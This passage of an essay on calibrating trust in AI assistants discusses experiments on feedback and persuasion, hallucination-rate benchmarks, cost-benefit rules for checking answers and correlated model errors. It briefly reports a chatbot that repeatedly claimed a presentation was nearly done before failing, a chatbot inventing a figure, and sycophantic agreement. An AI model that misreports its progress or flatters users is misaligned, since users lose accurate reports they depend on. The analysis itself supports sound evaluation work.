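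Inferences learned from people can also be right about a model that doesn't resemble a person, if the model hardly ever fails. If the better model in the calculus example learned single-variable calculus, the student's inference would be correct, and she would get 300 right answers. For tasks like those in *Humanity's First Exam*, someone who assumes that a leading model can do simple things will usually be right, even though she learned to assume this from dealing with people.

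As a model improves, more of its fluent answers are true, so a reader who trusts them is right more often. But if its prose is just as smooth when it is wrong, fluency still can't help her find the remaining mistakes. To help her find them, the model has to write differently when it is unsure, and training on stated confidence tries to make it do so.

Partial improvement also helps some users more than others. Suppose the better model learns to answer 90 of the 100 single-variable questions. The student gets 290 right answers and 10 wrong ones, compared with 100 right answers from the model that only does arithmetic. She is better off with the improved model unless a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A mistake in her homework is unlikely to do that much harm, so it is safe enough for her to assume that a model that solves hard problems will solve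 the easier ones. That assumption is too risky for the woman asking about her tablets, because a mistake could make her seriously ill, while a right answer may only save her a call to the pharmacist.

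## Whether people can correct their trust through experience

People start by judging AI assistants as they judge each other. This would matter much less if they learned where assistants go wrong as easily as a driver learns to fill up early when the fuel gauge sticks at a quarter full. The calculus student would see from her marks which kind of question the model had got wrong, and would do those questions herself.

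The default view and the evidence view both depend on this sort of learning. Believing an assistant until there is a reason for doubt is dangerous unless an unreliable assistant soon provides such reasons. A user who wants evidence of an assistant's reliability would naturally look to her months of using it, but those months aren't evidence if using a bad assistant feels much like using a good one.

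### Advisors that were always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. The students got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", GPT-4.5 (an OpenAI model that is no longer available), for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers counted how often students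 switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, the advisor that had always been right changed their minds 95 per cent of the time, the one that had been right half the time 80 per cent, and the one that had never been right 61 per cent. In the second experiment, 128 students never saw the correct answers, and the three figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent. Feedback made a difference, but most students who received it were still persuaded by an advisor that had been wrong all four times.

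The third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the advisor to persuade them. The fifth question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also chose at random which students would see the correct answers along the way. Students who saw them followed the previously helpful advisor 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Students who didn't see them followed the helpful advisor 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. Chance could easily produce this second gap, so these students probably didn't prefer the unhelpful advisor, but they showed no sign of having learned to avoid it.

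These figures are for students who had a conversation. Others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, which changed their minds 17 per cent of the time overall, against 42 per cent for conversations. As with conversations, the hints' track record mattered only to students who saw the correct answers.

It would be unfair to call the 67 per cent gullible, because those students had seen the advisor be right four times out of four, including twice when they were wrong. A reductionist would give roughly the same advice, to defer to a source with that record, though in this case it led the students to a false belief. The difference between 21 and 48 per cent is more worrying, because the advisor had the same record of failure with both groups and only one group found out about it.

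Students without feedback did catch some of the advisor's mistakes. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. Yet on the last question they trusted the advisor as much as if it had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. This was fairly sensible, because 45 per cent of the answers that people in these experiments gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, so a student could infer very little from a disagreement about who had made the mistake.

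These students rejected particular claims but stayed just as open to the next one. This is awkward for Elizabeth Fricker's account of monitoring, and for non-reductionists who rely on an alert hearer. On both views, a hearer who notices something wrong in what a speaker says becomes warier of the speaker.

They also trusted the advisor from the start. A good record did little to raise their trust, but a bad one lowered it once they knew about it. Jones and colleagues find the high starting point troubling, but it is reasonable to react more to failure than to success. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be a good one that is right 95 per cent of the time or a poor one that is right 60 per cent of the time. One right answer raises the chance that it is a good one from 50 to 61 per cent, while one wrong answer lowers it to 11 per cent. A mistake is therefore much stronger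 evidence than a right answer, and a user who never finds out about the mistakes is left with her first impression.

Even with feedback, students couldn't tell why the advisor was so often wrong. In the first experiment, those with the worst advisor thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. A user may likewise learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable but not whether to expect bad answers on the hardest questions or wherever a company has something to sell.

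Conditions in the experiments were harsher than in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions that most people find very hard, told the advisor to defend false answers as persuasively as it could, and paid nothing for accuracy. Ordinary assistants are right much more often, and their users can look things up. All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from students at one American university, over five short conversations. The 48 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often assistants mislead people. The effect of feedback is better supported, because it appeared when comparing the first two experiments and again when the researchers assigned feedback at random.

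### Learning to discount an assistant's confidence

People learn to discount the certainty of a colleague who is certain about everything. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do the same with an AI. Each of 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, from 0 to 100 per cent. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

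For one group of participants, the AI was mostly right when its confidence was above 50 per cent and mostly wrong when it was below. For a second group, the AI was overconfident, and the dividing line was 75 per cent. For a third, it was underconfident, and the line was 25 per cent. For the fourth, the confidence was reversed, so the AI was usually right when its confidence was low.

Over 50 rounds, the first three groups learned quickly. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, their judgements improved from 62 to 86 per cent correct with the ordinary AI, from 55 to 87 with the overconfident one, and from 62 to 88 with the underconfident one. People with the backwards AI improved on average from 42 to 69 per cent, but by the researchers' standard, 44 per cent of them never learned, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of the people in the other groups.

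Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short formula. Let c be the confidence that the AI states and v the chance that a person gives it of being right. Then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's basic trust in the AI, and w is how much weight she puts on its stated confidence. When the AI states 50 per cent, the last term is zero and only b counts. People began with b at about 0.6, so they gave the AI a 65 per cent chance of being right when it stated 50 per cent. After each round, b and w shift in proportion to the difference between what happened and what the person expected. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 for people with the overconfident AI, so they took a stated 50 per cent to mean about 13 per cent.

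For the people who failed with the backwards AI, w fell to about zero, so they had stopped paying attention to its confidence. This protected them from being misled, but they also missed a clue that the others had learned to read in reverse.

People can correct for a boastful or a timid AI within 50 answers if it states its confidence as a number each time and they learn immediately whether it was right. Neither is usually true for the woman with the two medicines. Li and Steyvers also gave their AI very different levels of confidence for right and wrong answers, and someone who interpreted those levels perfectly would have judged 97 per cent of the answers correctly. If an assistant sounds about as sure when it is wrong as when it is right, a user can learn from practice to trust it less overall, but not to pick out its mistakes.

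### Slow learning, and lessons carried to another task

Most people use the same assistant for many things, and what they learn about it from one task may mislead them about the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten items each. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. After every item, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

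Participants carried their opinions of the AI from task to task. If one person rated it 10 points higher than another at the end of a task, the first person's rating was still 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count this as a mistake, since a rational user would start each new task afresh. That seems too strict, because participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. But the habit is risky with current models because their abilities are so uneven.

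Participants also changed their minds slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner, who treats her starting opinion as if it came from answers she had already seen. If she starts out believing the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right, one wrong answer should lower her estimate to 7 out of 11, or 64 per cent. On average, participants moved about half as far as the ideal learner would, which in this example would leave them at 67 per cent. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy then strongly influenced whether they let it answer for them.

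*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that 67 per cent of the reported opinions didn't change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved, on average, about 95 per cent as far as the ideal learner's. The half-speed average therefore came from combining many reports that didn't change with a smaller number that changed almost as much as the ideal learner's.

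This doesn't prove that people learn well whenever they learn at all, because looking only at the reports that changed is bound to make the response look strong. A person who leaves the slider at 70 may also have become slightly more doubtful without recording it. But some participants never moved the slider in 30 items, even though they had the same prompt feedback as everyone else and saw results just as surprising. At the start, both their estimates and other people's were off by roughly 30 points on average. By the end, they were still off by about 30, while the others had cut their error to 21.

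Outside the laboratory, people may notice a chatbot's serious mistake and keep using it as before. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that it was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, leaving her to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. This pattern was common among participants who felt that AI made them more capable, and even serious errors did little to change how they used it.

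The researchers recruited people who used chatbots every day, so they probably missed anyone who had given up after a bad experience. People can also keep using a source without believing it. A medical student in the study discovered that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice, and shrugged this off, saying "it isn't supposed to be reliable". He said that his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any. Yet he had gone through a long conversation before he realised the figure was wrong. A general belief that an assistant makes mistakes does little to protect someone who accepts each answer as it comes.

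### Whether people do better with one another

All this counts against trust in AI in particular only if people are better at correcting their trust in each other. People are hardly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. The speakers were strangers they had met only briefly, and the judges had no training or equipment for detecting lies.

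They also usually faced as many lies as truths, which *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, calls "ubiquitous" in this field. Everyday life doesn't have that even mix. As Levine points out, people judge truths more accurately than lies, so their overall accuracy depends on how common lies are.

If 95 of every 100 statements a woman hears are honest, and she sorts them as well as Bond and DePaulo's judges did, she will classify about 60 of them correctly. If she believed everyone, she would be right 95 times. When she suspects a lie, the chance that it is one is only 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before she suspected anything. On these figures, trust in strangers depends almost entirely on how rare lies are rather than on skill at spotting liars.

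People may be poor at this partly for the same reason the students were poor at judging their advisor. Bond and DePaulo report the psychologist Paul Ekman's view that inadequate feedback is one cause of failure. People who lie successfully seldom confess afterward.

People are somewhat better at telling which advisors are knowledgeable. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, who asked people to guess the dates of historical events and gave them another person's estimates. People gave more weight to good advisors even though nobody told them the right dates. An advisor who dates the signing of the American constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the answer, and one who offers a range of nine hundred years is clearly unsure. An assistant's errors are usually not this easy to spot, because it can back up an unlikely answer with a plausible explanation.

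In a later experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, people without feedback came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. Judging advisors this way is reasonable when people are right more often than not, because a good advisor will then agree with them more often than a bad one. It fails with a sycophantic assistant, which would earn trust by agreeing, just as a knowledgeable person does.

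Jones and colleagues compared the two kinds of advisor in their fourth experiment. In it, 263 American adults, most of them older than the students, took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and always saw the correct answer afterwards. Their final answer matched the AI's 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any record, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent. A perfect record then made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, but not the human's. On the last question, people gave way 90 per cent of the time to an AI that had always been right, and 55 per cent of the time to one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

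Nobody told the participants whether their advisor was a human or an AI, but 94 per cent of those with the AI guessed correctly. The human advisors were strangers with no special knowledge, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59 per cent of its conversations, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Some humans defending the right answer used weak arguments, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". People who followed whoever seemed to know more, as the children did with the dibleurs, would have sided with GPT-5 without having any special faith in AI. The experiment can't show whether this happened or whether people trust machines more than each other. Because the human advisors weren't experts, it also doesn't show that people would trust an assistant over a pharmacist.

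It does suggest that human speech gives listeners a little protection that AI text may not. Human advisors persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33 per cent when they argued for a false one. They did worst, at 26 per cent, when they argued for a false answer after getting the question right themselves, and best, at 74 per cent, when they argued for a true answer after getting it wrong. Arguing against their own first answer therefore seems to have hurt them only when that answer was right. GPT-5 succeeded 78 per cent of the time with true answers and 63 per cent with false ones. That gap could be due to chance, but so could the fact that it is smaller than the human advisors' gap.

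The claim that trust in AI is less justified than trust in people is only partly right. People can't reliably catch a bad human source through conversation either. But a pharmacist's customers don't have to do all the checking themselves, because she is licensed and fears blame. An assistant's users are worse off unless testers or its developers do some of the checking for them.

### When the truth comes back

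What a user can learn from experience also depends on what she asks. A programmer who asks for code to sort a list of names can run it and look at the result. Biswas and colleagues mention that users can often verify an answer by running code, checking grammar or following up citations. A user can also check directions to a hotel by following them. Default trust is a reasonable way to start on such questions, as long as mistakes do little harm. The user discovers most mistakes early, and after a few dozen answers she has a fair idea of how good the assistant is.

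Even here, she learns only about the part she tests. Code can sort the names correctly and still leave the program open to attack. Rare mistakes also take a long time to appear. If an assistant gets one answer in a hundred wrong, someone who checks 50 answers has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. To rule out an error rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, she would need to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes. A programmer might check that many in a few weeks, but few people ask 300 questions about drug interactions in a lifetime.

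People who ask an assistant about a tax rule may find out late, or never, whether the answer was right. Suppose a self-employed decorator asks whether she can claim the cost of her work clothes. The assistant says yes, she sends in her return, and she hears nothing. The tax office may have accepted the claim or never looked at it, so she learns little from hearing nothing. If it does object, the letter may arrive two years later, when the company has replaced the model several times and what she learns about the old one is out of date. Jones and colleagues put financial, dietary and career advice in the same group. They add that results often have several causes. For example, an applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the assistant's covering letter was at fault or somebody else was better qualified.

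The woman with the two medicines might expect to find out within days whether the answer was right, but feeling well is weak evidence that it was. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the medicines are safe together, and an unsafe combination would make one person in 50 ill. If she takes them and feels fine, her confidence should rise only to 90.2 per cent, since she would probably have felt fine even if the combination were unsafe. After a dozen such experiences with different medicines, she may believe that her assistant has a perfect record. Mistaken warnings are even harder to discover. If the assistant warns her against a safe combination, she won't take it, so she will never find out that it was safe.

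On some questions, a user will never learn from later events that an assistant was wrong. If it gives her a false account of why the Roman Republic fell, nothing in her life will go wrong as a result. Jones and colleagues put historical, political and interpersonal matters in this category because many of them are never decisively resolved. Plenty of historical claims do have a known answer, such as the date of a battle or the source of a quotation, but the user has to look it up, and if she doesn't, she can be wrong for decades without noticing.

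People probably form much of their opinion of an assistant from questions where they soon find out whether it was right, and then apply that opinion to other questions. If the decorator also writes code, and now thinks her assistant is right about code 95 per cent of the time instead of 60, the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured would raise her starting confidence in its tax advice by 10 to 14 percentage points, though her experience with code gives her very little reason for the increase.

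A non-reductionist can thus let experience correct the user's default trust in answers about code, but on tax and medicines her reasons for doubt must come from elsewhere, such as a newspaper report or a published test. A reductionist can accept the user's own record of checked answers as evidence about code, but she needs other people's tests for the rest. When experience would be slow to show whether an answer was right, the user can find out sooner by checking it before she acts. The decorator could read the rule on the tax office's website before sending in her return, and she would know the same afternoon whether the assistant had been right.

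## How far to rely on a given answer

The decorator could look up the rule on work clothes, but few people will look up every answer. Checking them all would often take as long as not asking the assistant at all, though a user who never checked would sooner or later act on a serious mistake. Calibrated reliance means relying on an answer more when it is likely to be right and less when a mistake would do a lot of harm. This requires a rough idea of how likely the answer is to be right and a rule for handling the chance that it is wrong.

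### The chance that an answer is right

Published scores seldom directly show how likely a given answer is to be correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance count the same. A user who already has an answer wants to know how often the model is right when it gives one.

She can work this out from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software without web search or other tools, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke, to one decimal place.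 The correct figure is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model would have to check a table counts as not attempted.

On the current version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore answered 12 per cent incorrectly, and it either answered the remaining 9 per cent partly correctly or did not attempt them. Excluding that 9 per cent, about 87 per cent of its answers were correct.

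Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. For Fable 5.2 this is 12 out of 21, or 57 per cent. So when the model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, but far fewer than half of its answers are wrong. If k is the share of questions a model gets right and h is its hallucination rate, the chance that an answer is right is

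k / (k + (1 − k)h).

A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a high chance that a given answer is right. A model that knew the answer to only one question in ten, and had a hallucination rate of 8 per cent on the rest, would give 10 right answers and about 7 wrong ones for every hundred questions.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon knows less than Fable 5.2 but guesses much less often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives its accuracy as 58 per cent and its hallucination rate as 11 per cent at high reasoning effort. At medium effort, the hallucination rate is 4 per cent. The article also gives figures for two other models, and the formula converts all these figures into the number a user needs.

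| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Chance that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Argon's answers are the most likely to be right, but half the time it gives no clear answer. Compared with Carbon, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per hundred questions and about 7 more wrong ones. Someone who acted on every answer would therefore do better with Fable 5.2 than with Carbon, unless a wrong answer did about three times as much harm as a right one did good.

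### From test questions to everyday ones

The 87 per cent figure comes from questions chosen to be hard, so it doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 gets one in eight everyday questions wrong. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on leading models and kept a set that were hard for the models. For the current version, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. People mostly ask about better-known things, and an assistant that can search doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

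Other differences make everyday use riskier than the test. Few users tell an assistant to answer only when it is confident. Users also leave out relevant details. The woman with the two medicines may not mention her kidney disease, and an answer that is right for most people could then be wrong for her.

Developers have published figures that better reflect ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts errors in real ChatGPT conversations in which the model could search the web. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got 4.5 per cent of claims wrong, and 4.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9 and 20.6 per cent.

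OpenAI later tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that resembled real conversations. AIgazine reported that 0.8 per cent of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8 per cent of its responses had a major error. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made wrong claims 1.1 per cent of the time on the same test, so most of the apparent fall from 4.5 per cent to 0.8 came from changing the test.

How far to rely on an answer depends on how much of it the user needs to be right. If she needs only one fact, the relevant figure is the error rate for individual claims. If she needs every claim to be right, as she might with instructions for rewiring a plug, the chance of an error grows with the number of claims. Ten claims that are each 99 per cent likely to be right, and whose errors are unrelated, have only about a 90 per cent chance of all being right.

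*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes a test of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. An outside company, Oumi, ran 4,326 searches and found that the summaries were right 85 per cent of the time in October, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest questions, and 91 per cent of the time in February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Google objected that the study used one AI model to grade another and that its benchmark, SimpleQA, contained wrong answers. SimpleQA also consists largely of questions about obscure facts, so the summaries are probably wrong less often on common questions.

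Announcements that a model has improved often leave out how often it still makes false claims, which users need to know. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, according to OpenAI, the model made 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts. The rate of false claims could have fallen from 10 per cent to about 5, or from 1 per cent to about 0.5. Someone deciding whether to check an answer about her tax would treat those two models very differently.

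An assistant's error rate depends on the question and on whether it looked up the answer. For specialist questions that a leading model answers from memory, one wrong answer in eight is a reasonable starting estimate. For common questions that it has looked up, the rate may be one in a hundred or lower. If the woman can't tell which kind of question she is asking about her tablets, it is safer to assume the higher rate.

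### When to act and when to check

Suppose that acting on an answer gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance that it is right, acting brings an average of pG − (1 − p)L. This is more than zero only when

p > L / (L + G).

When acting on a wrong answer would do as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, the user should act if the answer is more likely right than wrong. When the harm would be nine times the good, she needs to be 90 per cent sure. If she is 87 per cent sure, she can act without checking only if the harm would be less than about 6.7 times the good.

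She can often check first. Suppose a check costs c and always shows whether the answer is right. If she would otherwise have acted on the answer, the check saves her L whenever the answer is wrong, so it is worth making when

c < (1 − p)L.

Suppose an answer is 87 per cent likely to be right, a user gains 20 points by acting on a right answer, and checking uses up 5 points. If a mistake would lose her 100 points, checking prevents an average loss of 13 and is worth doing. She gains 12.4 points on average if she checks first and 4.4 if she doesn't. If a mistake would lose her 20 points, checking prevents an average loss of only 2.6, so she should act without checking. She then gains 14.8 points on average, compared with 12.4 if she checks first.

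If an answer is too risky to act on unchecked, the choice is between checking it and doing nothing. Suppose a right answer gains her 10 and a mistake loses her 100, so that she would need to be 91 per cent sure to act without checking. She isn't that sure, so unless she checks, she does nothing and gains nothing. If she checks, she gains 10 in the 87 per cent of cases where the answer is right. That averages 8.7, which is more than the 5 she loses by checking.

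The woman with the two medicines can check the assistant's reassurance with a five-minute call to the pharmacist. If the reassurance had a 13 per cent chance of being wrong, the call would be worth making whenever a mistake would cause her more than about 38 minutes of trouble. If the chance were only 1 per cent, the threshold would be 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. A serious reaction to her tablets could easily cause more trouble than that, so she should ring even if assistants are right about such questions 99 times out of 100.

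If the assistant instead tells her not to take the two together, she only has to wait until she has spoken to the pharmacist, which usually does little harm even if the warning was mistaken. She can therefore reasonably heed a warning that is much less certain than a reassurance would have to be. But she shouldn't stop taking the antibiotic because of the warning alone, since leaving an infection untreated can do harm too.

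Developers could build the same rule into their tests of models. As The Decoder reported, OpenAI has proposed tests with "confidence thresholds", which deduct points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". If a test gives one point for a right answer and deducts L points for a wrong one, a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above L / (L + 1). AA-Omniscience deducts one point, so its net score suits a user for whom a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good. The woman would want a test that deducted 99 points or more. She could also tell her assistant to answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure, but this helps only as far as its confidence matches its accuracy.

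### Asking a second assistant

Instead of ringing anyone, she might ask another company's assistant the same question. If the two assistants agree, that is less convincing than agreement between two independent witnesses, because assistants learn from much of the same text and may read the same mistaken page when they search.

Elliot Kim and colleagues studied shared mistakes across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also reported in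 2025 that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Suppose two assistants each answer a thousand yes-or-no questions and each is right 87 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right about 757 times and both wrong about 17 times, so when they agree, they are right almost 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose each is still right 87 per cent of the time, but the second is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. They are then both right 805 times and both wrong 65 times, so when they agree, they are right less than 93 per cent of the time. The second assistant disagrees with only 65 of the first one's 130 wrong answers, compared with about 113 if their errors were unrelated.

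Consulting a second assistant can still be worthwhile. Suppose it costs 1 per question and, when the two assistants disagree, the user settles the matter with a conclusive check that costs 5. Over a thousand questions they disagree 130 times, so she spends 1,650. If each mistake would have cost 40, she avoids losses of 2,600 and is 950 better off. Checking every answer conclusively would cost 5,000 and avoid losses of 5,200, leaving her only 200 better off. But if each mistake costs 100, checking everything is much better, because the second assistant misses half the mistakes. A second assistant is therefore most useful for moderately important questions, and the woman should still call the pharmacist.

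A user can make the second opinion somewhat more independent by choosing a different company's assistant, asking it to work from a different kind of source, and not showing it the first answer, since it may simply agree. People share errors too, so agreement between two pharmacists who learned from the same outdated textbook is also weaker evidence than agreement between two who learned independently.

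### Answers that carry their own check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If someone asks which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633 and the assistant replies 89 and 97, she can multiply them in a few seconds. Her belief then rests on her own arithmetic, so the assistant's reliability no longer matters. The same is true when she asks for the name of a film she half remembers and recognises it on sight. In the rule above, c is close to zero in these cases, so she should check even if little is at stake.

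The strongest check is a formal proof that a simple program can verify, as Duede and Davey propose. Running code is a weaker check because it shows only what the code does with the inputs the user tries. Looking up a quotation shows whether the words are genuine, but the user may have to read the surrounding page to see whether the writer was stating a view or making fun of it.

Marchal and colleagues say that trust in AI systems should rest partly on falsifiability, along with demonstrable competence and good epistemic conduct. An assistant can make its answers easier to refute by stating exactly what it claims and giving its source. For example, a user can check "The leaflet for this antibiotic lists your tablet under the medicines to avoid" in a minute, whereas "Your tablets may interact with some antibiotics" is almost impossible to prove wrong.

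Omissions are much harder to catch in this way. If an assistant lists four precautions, a user can look up all four without discovering that a fifth is missing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

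An assistant that says "Yes, you can take them together" is claiming that the two medicines have no harmful interaction. A quotation can prove this by itself only if it comes from a source that would list any such interaction. An official leaflet and the database on the pharmacist's screen are both meant to be such sources. If the assistant links to a patient's blog post about taking both medicines without trouble, the woman can read it, but the post doesn't settle her question.

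### Whether a better source should replace one's own judgment

Often a user already has an opinion when she asks. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people should let a legitimate authority's directives replace their own reasons, instead of weighing the two together. He thought they would act better by following the authority than by working out each case themselves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. She argued that if someone is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by judging for herself, she should let the authority's belief replace her own reasons for and against. Philosophers call this preemption.

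Much of the argument's appeal comes from the better source's record. Suppose a user is right about 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions, her assistant is right about 87 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In a hundred questions, they disagree about 35 times, and the assistant is right in 26 of these and she is right in 9. Unless she can tell which 9 they are, she is almost three times as likely to be wrong as right when she sticks to her own answer, so she would do best to follow the assistant whenever they disagree.

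But her own opinion still helps her judge how likely the assistant's answer is to be right. The chance is 94 per cent when she agrees with it and 74 per cent when she disagrees. She should choose the assistant's answer either way, but be quicker to check it when she disagrees. If a check costs 5, an answer she agrees with is worth checking only if a mistake would cost more than about 83, while one she disagrees with is worth checking if a mistake would cost more than about 19. So Zagzebski's view is a good guide to which answer to pick, but a poor one to how sure she should be of it. These figures assume that she formed her opinion before reading the answer and didn't reveal it in her question.

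Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless when an authority says something outrageous. If an expert's word has replaced all of a person's own reasons, they have no way to recognise that the expert has gone badly wrong or is abusing their trust. Suppose an assistant told the woman to take ten times her usual dose. She ought to refuse, and her reason would be what she already knows about her tablets. A defender of Zagzebski can reply that such an answer shows the assistant isn't an authority on this matter, but the woman can see this only by using the reasons that preemption was supposed to have set aside.

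Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose word is often very strong evidence but still only one piece of it. This approach suits AI assistants especially well because their mistakes can be very unlike a person's. An assistant that is better than the woman at pharmacology may still misread the name on a photographed box that she can see for herself.

### People with AI and AI alone

People who combine an assistant's answers well with their own knowledge should do better than either they or the assistant would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in 2024 by pooling the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This shortfall was concentrated in decision-making tasks and appeared when the AI was better than the people.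 When the people were better, the combination tended to beat both. Most of these experiments used older systems that made a narrow kind of prediction, so they are weaker evidence about conversation with an assistant.

In a 2024 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 seem to have made little use of advice that was better than their own first thoughts. However, a written case organised in advance is easier for a model than a patient in a consulting room.

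Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do about it. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Users often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always take up the right suggestion when a model made it. How far the woman can rely on a model's test score therefore depends on how well she asks her question. She should type the exact names and doses of both medicines and mention any other condition she has.

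These results count against assuming that a human check automatically makes an AI answer safer. People who overrule good answers as readily as bad ones make outcomes worse. But the results don't show that people should hand decisions over to AI. An average doesn't show the cases in which a person caught a dangerous mistake, and in some work one such catch is worth many small losses.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

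To tell whether people rely on AI too much or too little, researchers have to look at what they do when it is right and when it is wrong, not just how often they follow it. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. From this they calculate two figures. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

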